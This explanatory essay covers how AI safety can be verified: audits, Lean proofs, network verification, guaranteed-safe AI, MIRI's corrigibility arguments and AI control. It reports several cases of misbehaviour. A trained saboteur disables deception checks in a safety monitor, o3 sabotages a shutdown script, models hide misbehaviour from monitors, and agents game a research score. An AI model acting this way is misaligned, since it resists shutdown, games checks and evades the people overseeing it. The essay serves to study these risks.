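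Finding nothing wrong with a model can be weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective, and that a method for detecting such objectives never raises a false alarm. A detection would prove that the objective is there, but if the method finds nothing, the remaining risk depends on how often it detects objectives that do exist.

| Chance that the method detects a real problem | Risk that remains after a clean result |
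|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Lindsey and colleagues judge that finding no problem with their own method would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking a model safe, because the method could easily have missed one. Researchers can estimate how often a method detects problems by testing it on models with planted ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of 56 such models, each with a hidden behaviour. But a method that finds planted problems might do worse on ones that arise naturally, and capable models might learn to represent their plans in ways that known tools cannot read.

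Behavioural audits have the same weakness. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They tested it on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company openly. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to judge the models. In one transcript, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor just made it stop checking for deception.

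The researcher identified all five models correctly, and was more than 97% sure that the three saboteurs were trying to do harm. The automated auditor's summary had flagged only one of the three, and the researcher caught the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts. The researcher was less sure about the two harmless models, putting the chance that each was a saboteur below 50% but unable to rule it out. One of them had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. In a real audit, Anthropic would have had to investigate both further before releasing them.

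## Proof and verification without understanding

An auditor who can't rule out that a model is a saboteur may still be able to check a specific thing it made. If the check covers everything that matters, it makes no difference who produced the thing or why. Mathematical proofs are the best example, because a computer can check every step.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. An author writes definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof, which may use small programs called "tactics" to fill in missing steps. Lean then expands all of this into full detail, and a program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules.

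For example, the sum of two even numbers is even. Formally, if a = 2j and b = 2k, there is a whole number m with a + b = 2m. A proof can use m = j + k, and the kernel confirms that 2j + 2k = 2(j + k) follows from the rule for multiplying out brackets. The kernel would reject a proof that used m = j × k, whether a professor or a language model had written it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considered writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because, although a model may make things up, the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

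On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979, and OpenAI released another later that day. The conjecture concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, too, the two formulas differ only in their signs. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives the example of a table of the digits 1 to 9, which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table, but Valiant conjectured that there is no fast way to calculate the permanent using only addition and multiplication.

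"Fast" here means that an n × n table takes at most about n^k operations, for some fixed k. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the lower bounds that the two companies' models proved. Anthropic's can be written as

n^(c × (ln n)^(1/3)),

where c is a positive constant. The exponent keeps growing with n, so it eventually exceeds any fixed k. OpenAI's bound has 1/4 in place of 1/3 and is slightly weaker.

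*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Anthropic proof consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. An internal Claude model found the proof and wrote both the paper and the Lean code. Aaronson writes that the Lean versions of the two proofs certify them considerably beyond what mathematicians normally demand of a journal paper. Getting that assurance did not require anyone to know how the models work.

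People need not understand the proof either. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve optimisation problems even approximately. A Lean certificate guaranteed that the theorem was true, but Aaronson reported on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture, called a code at the centre of OpenAI's proof "some alien craziness".

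### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean can verify the proof of a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether the statement means what readers think it does. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk".

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a statement written in Lean can differ from the intended theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone might state this in Lean for all "natural numbers", forgetting that these include 0 in Lean. The statement would then be false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as well-formed, but it has no valid proof, so anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake.

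People are more likely to be misled when the statement proved is true but weaker than the one advertised. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the Xena Project found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. The website Artificial Wasteland found the same fault in its own pages. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six different checkers accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but thirteen statements on its pages were stronger than what the files proved.

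Comparing the two statements can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions on the list. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, because a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

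A formalisation can pass the checks of the proof assistant Lean without proving the intended result. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, using deep theorems from algebraic number theory that nobody had yet added to Lean's libraries. Park describes two teams' attempts to formalise the disproof. One team's automated system replaced the missing theorems with placeholder structures that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. The other team completed a formalisation, but only by assuming the two deepest theorems it needed.

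The second team's version is still useful, because anyone who reads its statement can see which theorems it assumes, and mathematicians proved those long ago. The placeholders are worse, since they make an unfinished proof look finished. Lean has tools for finding some of these gaps. An author can mark a missing step with "sorry", and a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on will reveal any "sorry" it relies on, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. But that command does not list assumptions written into the theorem's own statement or show that a definition is empty. A reader who knows the mathematics still has to find those problems.

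The Lean manual advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For the most serious cases, it recommends that a person write the statement in a separate, trusted file and that a tool called comparator then check that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. This is a sensible division of work because the person has to understand only the statement, which may be a few lines long, and can leave millions of lines of proof to the machine.

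### Errors in the checker

The checker is a program and can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker independently written in another programming language. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof was invalid and exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed in its current version.

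Paulson (2026) commented in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Lean's developers responded by proving the checkers correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Some trust is still needed, because the original kernel checks that proof and the proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. But an error would now probably have to get past several quite different programs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being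 asked to.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Programs are harder to specify than theorems, but some of their properties are simple to state. Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for crashes in open-source software by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it can only try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The number of possible 64-million-byte files has more than 150 million digits.

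Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude turn such tests into proofs for 123 libraries. A fuzzing test tries some inputs to see whether the program crashes, while the proof covers all inputs up to a limit. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, far more than any person could read. By comparison, experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel.

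Claude also found bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. A Russian report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describes hundreds of these bugs, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allotted memory.

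EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library. The proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, if its input is smaller than 64 MB and it runs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They do not cover other ways of using the libraries, or a physical chip that departs from the model. They also do not show that the results are correct, so an image library that turned every picture upside down could have the same guarantee.

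Some software also has an exact description of correct behaviour. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for its format. Most programs have no such standard, and their users have only a rough idea of what they want.

### Bounds on a neural network

Proofs about what an AI system produces don't establish what the system will do next. To get a guarantee about a neural network itself, a verifier can calculate what the network might output for a range of inputs at once.

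Suppose a neuron computes relu(x₁ − x₂), where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, the smallest possible difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Both are positive, so relu changes nothing, and these two subtractions are enough to show that the output lies in [0.3, 0.7] for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

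Now suppose the next layer adds x₂ to the result:

relu(x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

Adding the intervals [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.6] gives [0.7, 1.3]. The true range is only [0.9, 1.1], because the two appearances of x₂ cancel and the output is just x₁. The interval method gives a wider range because it treats the two appearances as separate variables. To reach 0.7, x₂ would have to be 0.6 in its first appearance and 0.4 in its second. The bounds are still correct, but three times too wide. In a deep network, where every input affects the output along many paths, this looseness builds up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

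A better verifier keeps the formula x₁ − x₂ + x₂ and simplifies it before putting in numbers. This is harder when the verifier can't determine whether relu will change its input. If x₂ could be anything from 0.4 to 1.2, x₁ − x₂ would lie between −0.3 and 0.7. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. The output is x₁ if x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and x₂ otherwise. So the output is the larger of the two inputs and lies in [0.9, 1.2], while plain intervals would give [0.4, 1.9].

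Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Modern verifiers avoid most of this work by enclosing the ReLU function between straight lines, which gives slightly loose bounds. They split a neuron into two cases only when the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

### What verifiers can handle

A standard test for these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Researchers trained 45 networks for it, each with 300 ReLU neurons. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, including that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Some of the proofs took hours, but later verifiers often take only seconds.

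Developers of such tools have compared them every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Its problems have included controllers, database components, power grid calculations and image classifiers. The largest image classifier, VGG-16, has about 138 million weights, but the properties tested for it concern tiny changes to a picture, in some cases to only a few pixels. The transformers in the competition have had fewer than 100,000 weights. GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many weights as VGG-16, and leading models in 2026 are larger still. Researchers have also turned explanations of very small transformers into compact proofs of the models' accuracy, but they have not done this for working language models either.

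Besides the problem of size, most of these proofs cover only a narrow kind of property. A typical one is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every picture that differs from a given picture by at most a small amount in each pixel. A verifier can work with this property because it is exact, but it does not guarantee that the network recognises stop signs. A strip of tape on a sign changes some pixels by a lot, so a network could be provably robust in this sense and still misread the sign. Proving that a network recognises stop signs would require an exact description of all the pictures that show one. Nobody can write that description, which is part of the reason for using a network.

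### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a way round the size problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The group included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Their approach has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the things outside it.
2. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
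3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may be about a probability instead of a certainty.

A simple example shows how this can work without any account of how the AI works internally. Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a water tank, and the water must never exceed 90 °C. The world model is that one minute of heating adds at most 3 degrees, that the water does not warm while the heater is off, and that the thermometer is wrong by at most 1 degree. A small program between the AI system and the heater allows a minute of heating only if the thermometer shows 86 degrees or less. At a reading of 86, the water is at most 87 degrees, so after another minute it is at most 90. At higher readings, the heater stays off. If the water starts at 90 degrees or below, it therefore never exceeds that limit,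 whether the AI system is well-meaning, hostile or choosing at random.

The guarantee depends on the world model. If the model leaves out the possibility that a switch jams and keeps the heater on, the proof is still valid but the water may boil. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes this objection to the whole approach. Proofs are about symbols, and they apply to the physical world only as far as the model matches it. Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most are far too complex to model well enough. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, someone would need a model of what it could do in a human body. Even with a good model, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubts that AI will improve enough to overcome these problems before the dangers arrive. Finally, other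 people can't rely on a proof about a physical machine alone, as they can with a proof in mathematics, because someone has to keep inspecting the machine to make sure it still matches the description.

Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's authors, replied to such criticisms in 2025 that guarantees in engineering are always relative to a model, and engineers rely on them anyway. A world model can allow for uncertainty, and it need only be accurate enough to keep the system within safe limits. The tank example needs no theory of how heat moves through water, just as Bethe needed only a limit on how fast burning air could produce heat. The authors also expect people to start with restricted uses, such as controlling a particular piece of infrastructure, where engineers already have good models.

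Dickson's doubt about AI progress has held up less well than the other objections. Claude's 180 million lines show that writing proofs is no longer the obstacle it was in 2024. But writing proofs faster does not give us a model of the human body or of how a society would react to an AI system's advice. Ammann's reply is convincing for a power grid or a water tank. Nobody, however, has a world model that would support a useful proof about an assistant that talks to millions of people and acts on the internet, and Dickson is right that many of the worst dangers lie in cases like this.

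Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave the idea its largest test by committing £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple designed and directed the programme, and Bengio joined as scientific director in 2024. It funded some teams to develop mathematical languages for world models and specifications, and others to study uses such as managing electricity grids. ARIA also planned to fund a new organisation to train AI systems for this work, but dropped that part in late 2025 because commercial AI models were improving so quickly. It concentrated instead on tools for modelling and verification. The change was sensible because general-purpose models had become good at writing proofs, but there were still few trustworthy specifications for those proofs to use.

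### Worst cases and restricted cases

Some critics argue that results in computer science rule out verified alignment in principle. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects these results.

| Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Does a relu network have a given simple property? | NP-complete |
| Does a simplified kind of transformer have a given simple property? | EXPSPACE-complete |
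| Does a system that can run any program have a given non-trivial alignment property? | Undecidable |
| Will the next action of a sufficiently general system cause harm? | Undecidable |

"NP-complete" means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most experts think none exists. "EXPSPACE-complete" problems are harder, because the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. "Undecidable" means no program can answer the question correctly in every case, however long it runs.

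No program can always tell whether another program would ever do harm. Suppose a checker could. Take any harmless program P and build a new one that runs P and, if P finishes, deletes the user's files. The new program does harm exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether P ever finishes. It follows from work Turing published in 1936 that no program can do that for every P.

The argument rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but leaves open whether any particular program can be checked. Whether a program ever crashes is also undecidable in general, yet Claude proved the answer for 239 entry points. Similarly, verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but verifiers settle questions about the ACAS Xu networks in seconds. Engineers can also build systems that are easy to check, for example by limiting the size of inputs, stopping a program after ten minutes, or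 putting a simple gate in front of the heater instead of analysing the network that controls it.

Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results, which do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify, and that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The heading "Alignment is not solvable" is therefore stronger than the argument beneath it, which is that nobody can expect a general procedure to certify alignment in every situation a system might meet. Großmann also cites Agarwal's proof that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify such a property when the possible inputs are unlimited.

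Großmann's other main argument is a stronger objection to verifying alignment, because faster computers and better proof methods would not overcome it. To verify that a system is aligned, someone has to state what it should be aligned with. People disagree about values and change their minds, and AI systems may influence what they come to want. Even a clear intention can depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which seems harmless. Then a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related kind of binding, and the same ability becomes dangerous. An earlier proof could not have taken the pathogen into account.

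Park suggests requiring AI systems that reason about serious matters to put their decisive claims in a form that machines can check. This would let an overseer reject some bad arguments without trusting the system that made them. Park adds that this requirement would not solve alignment, because a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly framed question.

Verification can replace an understanding of the producer only where people can write down exactly what they want, the proof is feasible, and any model of the world the proof uses is accurate. A company can ask for proof that a program never reads the password file, but it has no comparable statement for "gives honest advice" or "would not betray its users if it had the chance". To judge an AI model on those points, people have to understand something about it or accept evidence weaker than proof, such as test results or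 mathematical estimates.

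## The argument that alignment must wait for theory

The most determined opponents of relying on test results come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI has defended theory-first alignment for longer than any other organisation. Its researchers spent years trying to work out the theory, and it now campaigns for a halt to AI development until somebody solves alignment.

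### A theory for machines that did not exist yet

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They granted that in many fields practical applications had come before theory. But they argued that where mistakes can kill people, certain theoretical insights have to come first. Extensive testing would not be enough, even combined with a feeling that the system would keep working in other settings.

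MIRI used chess to explain the kind of insight it meant. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly, by going through every move and every reply to the end of the game and then working backwards. No computer can finish that calculation, but it shows what a practical program is approximating and why looking a few moves ahead should help. MIRI wanted a similar description of what a machine that reasons and acts in the world should be doing. Explaining why a particular system does this would have to wait until the system existed.

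Chess programs now depend less on Shannon's idea. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a transformer on a strong program's judgements of positions, and it played fast games at grandmaster level without looking ahead. People trust it because they have tested it and because losing a game does them no harm. Soares and Fallenstein were worried about machines whose mistakes would be far more harmful.

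Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018), published by MIRI, imagines a world with aeroplanes but without calculus or Newton's physics. Alfonso thinks pilots can point a craft at the Moon and steer as they go. Beth, who works at an institute much like MIRI, replies that nobody knows how to fire even an ideal cannonball so that it circles an airless Earth forever. Newton's physics supplies the answer. A ball falls 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over 7.9 kilometres, so a ball fired horizontally at 7.9 kilometres per second never gets closer to the ground. Anyone who could plot a route to the Moon would find this problem easy, so Beth is alarmed that her colleagues cannot solve it, even though nobody would travel there by cannon. She expects theory to raise the chance of success above zero, but not to make success certain.

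### The shutdown button

One of MIRI's cannonball problems concerns an off switch. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained such problems, lists three requirements for the switch. The AI system should want to keep it working, should not want to prevent anyone from pressing it, and should not want to cause it to be pressed.

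MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk Soares gave at Google, uses the example of a robot filling a cauldron with water. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for a full cauldron and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. There is a 50% chance that somebody will press its shutdown button before it finishes. The robot loses 1 point for the effort of disabling the button or pressing it itself. The designer has to decide how many points the robot gets for shutting down after the button is pressed.

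| Points for shutting down | Expected score if it leaves the button alone | If it disables the button | If it presses the button | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 | Disables it |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 | Presses it |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leaves it alone |

The robot leaves the button alone if shutting down earns it as much as finishing the job. Stuart Armstrong suggested this in 2010. A second online article called *Utility indifference* gives the general rule, which is to add a bonus for shutting down:

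bonus = best expected score without a press − best expected score from shutting down.

For the robot, this is 10 − 0 = 10. It expects 10 points whether or not the button works, so it has no reason to look after the button. If repairing a frayed wire would lose it a tenth of a point, it will leave the wire frayed. If it builds a second robot to help carry water, it has no reason to give that one a button. The online article adds that researchers have come to think this version of the rule is flawed. The article treats the minus sign as a warning, because an agent can sometimes gain by lowering the quantity being subtracted.

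Soares and colleagues examined several proposals and found that nobody had shown that any of them met every requirement, which left the problem "wide-open". A theory was supposed to supply the right quantity to maximise and a proof that any agent maximising it would keep its shutdown button, leave the button alone and pass it on to any systems the agent built.

The makers of language models do not write down points for each outcome, so a formula like this would not apply directly to their systems, but similar behaviour has appeared in them. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to let a script switch it off while it was working on mathematics problems. The model sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Even a perfect formula would not have prevented this, because nobody knows how to train a network so that it ends up maximising a chosen formula. This gap in knowledge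 was the main weakness of the agenda, and MIRI's researchers partly recognised it. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that they would spend about half of their time on a second agenda on machine-learning systems, including how to specify the right objective for them.

### From research to a call for a halt

MIRI's work produced some theory. In 2016 its researchers published an algorithm that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. But this was still far from a method for aligning a powerful system. In 2020 Soares wrote that a line of research MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left the same year.

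Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) likens the AI field to alchemy. Alchemists could produce striking effects from recipes but had no chemistry with which to predict what would happen next. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the book, maintains that a "chemistry" of AI is possible but far off. It gives the example of fire, which scientists understand and can control even though nobody can predict which ember will float off a burning log first.

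The supplement concedes that there may be no short, complete description of a language model. Its example of a fully understood system is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose engineers wrote every part by hand. It concludes that people should not try to turn something like ChatGPT into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Deep Blue is a discouraging example, though, because nobody has built a system with broad abilities by writing every part by hand.

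### The argument

MIRI's writers have put the case for theory-first alignment in many ways. Its core is roughly this:

1. Capability has a score that training can raise, since developers can check whether a program runs or an answer is right.
2. Good conduct in training fits many different goals, so it does not show which goal a system has.
3. Powerful systems will meet situations unlike their training, in which those goals lead to different actions.
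4. Some failures of a powerful system could not be undone.
5. So trial and error is not enough, and developers need to understand beforehand why a system will behave well.

The same behaviour can fit more than one goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a simple video game, where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran skilfully past it to the right-hand end. Soares and Fallenstein give an older example, of a system finding a solution its designers had not considered. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search would not have found that solution in a simulation that included only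 the features that seemed relevant.

The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the premises support. If trial and error is not enough, understanding how a system works is one remedy, but people could also restrict what the system can access or choose not to build it.

### Does the earlier mistake count against it?

Yudkowsky also doubted that anybody could build a capable AI without understanding intelligence, and developers have since done it. He may be underestimating trial and error again. His earlier mistake is a good reason to give his intuitions less weight, but none of the argument's premises depends on that claim. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that people might build generally intelligent systems before they understood enough to align them, and warned that this would be risky. Their view was closer to what happened than the one in Yudkowsky's posts of 2007 and 2008.

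### Whether models learn the values people intend

Many different goals could produce good behavior in training, but training does not make them all equally likely. In 2007 Yudkowsky imagined a wish-granting machine that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building. It blows up the building and flings her body clear. Language models correctly interpret such a request as one to get her out alive. They have learned from human writing what people mean by help, harm and fraud, so a developer may be able to train a model to act on these concepts as easily as on any others.

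Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* compares training a model to bringing up a child. Yudkowsky wants alignment researchers to think like computer security experts, who assume that an enemy will find every weakness. Pope replies that most fields, including child-rearing, do not take that attitude, and that a model in training does not face adversaries the way a computer system does.

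MIRI answers that knowing what people value is different from valuing it. A con artist, for example, has to understand trust well to exploit it. MIRI uses "orthogonality" for the principle that intelligence can serve any compact goal. The principle shows that a capable system could have a bad goal, but not that training is likely to produce one.

To argue that this outcome is likely and not just possible, MIRI needs a claim about what training favours. In January 2026 Amodei described the claim that a powerful AI would pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly as a hidden assumption. A commenter in the online discussion *On the adolescence of technology* answered that it was "a carefully argued conclusion". The usual argument is that training on long and difficult tasks rewards systems for pursuing an objective efficiently and dropping whatever gets in the way. This may be right about future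 systems, but today's language models are less single-minded than it predicts, since they generally follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests, though they also sometimes cheat. These models have also greatly weakened the idea that human values are too complicated for a machine to learn. But a model may have learned several concepts that would explain its good behaviour, and nobody can yet say which will guide it in an unfamiliar situation.

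### Whether weaker models give enough warning

In the discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda*, an early reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before there were advanced machines to study. The reader thought safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Events have supported this view. Much of what researchers now know about how models deceive, cheat and resist correction comes from experiments on language models, and MIRI's theory of ideal agents did not predict the details.

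Defenders of the argument reply that people survive the failures of weak systems because those systems can do only limited damage. An AI that could not get away with seizing control has a reason to behave well whatever its goal is. The first one that could get away with it would be in a new situation, so the good behaviour of earlier systems would be poor evidence of how it would act. Correcting a system can also teach it to conceal misbehaviour. Großmann cites experiments in which monitoring a model's written reasoning helped researchers catch misbehaviour, but training the model against the monitor encouraged it to hide what it was doing.

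How much this matters depends on how quickly capability grows. If systems become more capable over many generations, some will probably try to escape control and fail, and developers will learn from those failures. If most of the growth comes in one generation, there may be no such warning. MIRI expects too little warning and most empirical researchers expect more, but neither side can derive its forecast from a theory.

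Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon at the first attempt in 1969, which suggests that people can get something right the first time. Engineers had tested the parts separately, and earlier crews had flown the craft around the Moon. This example helps both sides. The engineers didn't need a failed landing to learn how to land a crew, but they could use Newton's laws to work out what their tests on Earth implied for a flight in space. Alignment researchers have no comparable way to predict a stronger model's behaviour from tests of a weaker one.

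### Partial knowledge

The people who made boilers and anaesthetics safer had only partial knowledge, and Bethe needed only a limit on how a fire in the atmosphere could behave. Partial knowledge might also be enough to make AI safer. In "AI control", developers assume that a model may be hostile and arrange its work so that it can do little harm. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested this in 2023, with GPT-4 as the untrusted model and the weaker GPT-3.5 as a trusted monitor. GPT-4 wrote programs and tried to hide a flaw in some of them. The monitor scored each program for suspicion, and people inspected the few with the highest scores.

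This method requires knowing what the suspect model can do but not what its goals are, so it is an alternative to a theory of goals, at least for now. It becomes less reliable as the capability gap between the suspect and the monitor widens, because a much stronger model may write flaws that no weaker model or person can recognise. Its supporters mostly see it as a way to get useful work out of early powerful systems while others look for something better.

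### The empirical school

Most alignment researchers at AI companies accept that advanced AI could be very dangerous, but expect to learn how to align it largely by experiment. Leike and colleagues (2018) asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Soares and Fallenstein had defined alignment by the goals a system reliably pursues. A behavioural definition is easier to test, but a system can more easily satisfy it for the wrong reasons.

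Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) argued that large models behave differently enough from small ones that safety researchers need access to the most advanced systems. It also said that nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Existing methods might be almost enough, alignment might take a great deal of scientific work, or it might be essentially unsolvable. In the last case, Anthropic thought its job would be to gather evidence of this and help warn people against building the most dangerous systems.

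The plan depends on people being able to tell which of these situations they are in. "Core Views" admits that the most pessimistic situation might look like the most optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. This concedes much of MIRI's point about good behavior in training. Unlike MIRI, Anthropic concludes that researchers should study the strongest systems and treat evidence of safety cautiously.

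Jan Leike, who led the 2018 paper and now works at Anthropic, has become more hopeful. In a January 2026 essay, "Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable", he pointed out that newer models misbehaved less than older ones in automated audits. This is evidence that developers can correct the faults their audits detect, but weaker evidence about faults the audits miss, particularly since models can often recognise a test.

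### Handing the problem to AI

Leike thinks people can use AI to help work out how to align a superintelligence. In 2022 he proposed the smaller goal of building an AI system that is good enough at alignment research to help with the rest, and aligned enough for people to trust its help. He argued that checking research is usually easier than doing it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team he co-led, which aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. He resigned in May 2024, saying that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

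In 2026 Anthropic researchers tried the idea on a problem that stands in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. A strong model learns a task from the error-ridden answers of a weak one, and the score is the share of the gap between them that training closes. A score of 100% means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Human researchers reached 23% after a week, and a group of Claude agents working in parallel for several more days reached 97%. But the agents' best method produced no significant improvement on one of Anthropic's commercial models, and some agents looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

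Soares and Fallenstein had already objected to such plans. They wrote that if an AI system has reasons to deceive its makers, the makers can't safely delegate any problem to it, including how to remove those reasons. They also argued that people need to know exactly what they are asking for. For example, someone who understands probability theory can ask a machine for faster ways to calculate probabilities, while someone who doesn't can only ask for good ways to change one's mind and can't reliably judge the answer.

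AI systems are now so good at mathematics that they may well be able to produce theory too. But a proposal for aligning a superintelligence would have no proof checker or reliable score, and some of the Claude agents tried to cheat even though their work had an exact score. Automated researchers will probably be most useful on the parts of alignment that people can turn into checkable problems, and they could do a great deal of that work quickly.

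### Estimates between testing and proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, is trying to make more of alignment checkable. It looks for "heuristic explanations", which use a network's structure to estimate how it will behave, without requiring a full proof or a person who understands the network.

Suppose a network leaks a password only if three of its neurons are active at once, and each is active on one random input in a thousand. A program that assumes the neurons are independent can multiply the three rates to estimate that the network leaks on one input in a billion. If the program then finds from the weights that two of the neurons always become active together, it corrects the estimate to one in a million.

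| Method | Rate of leaks |
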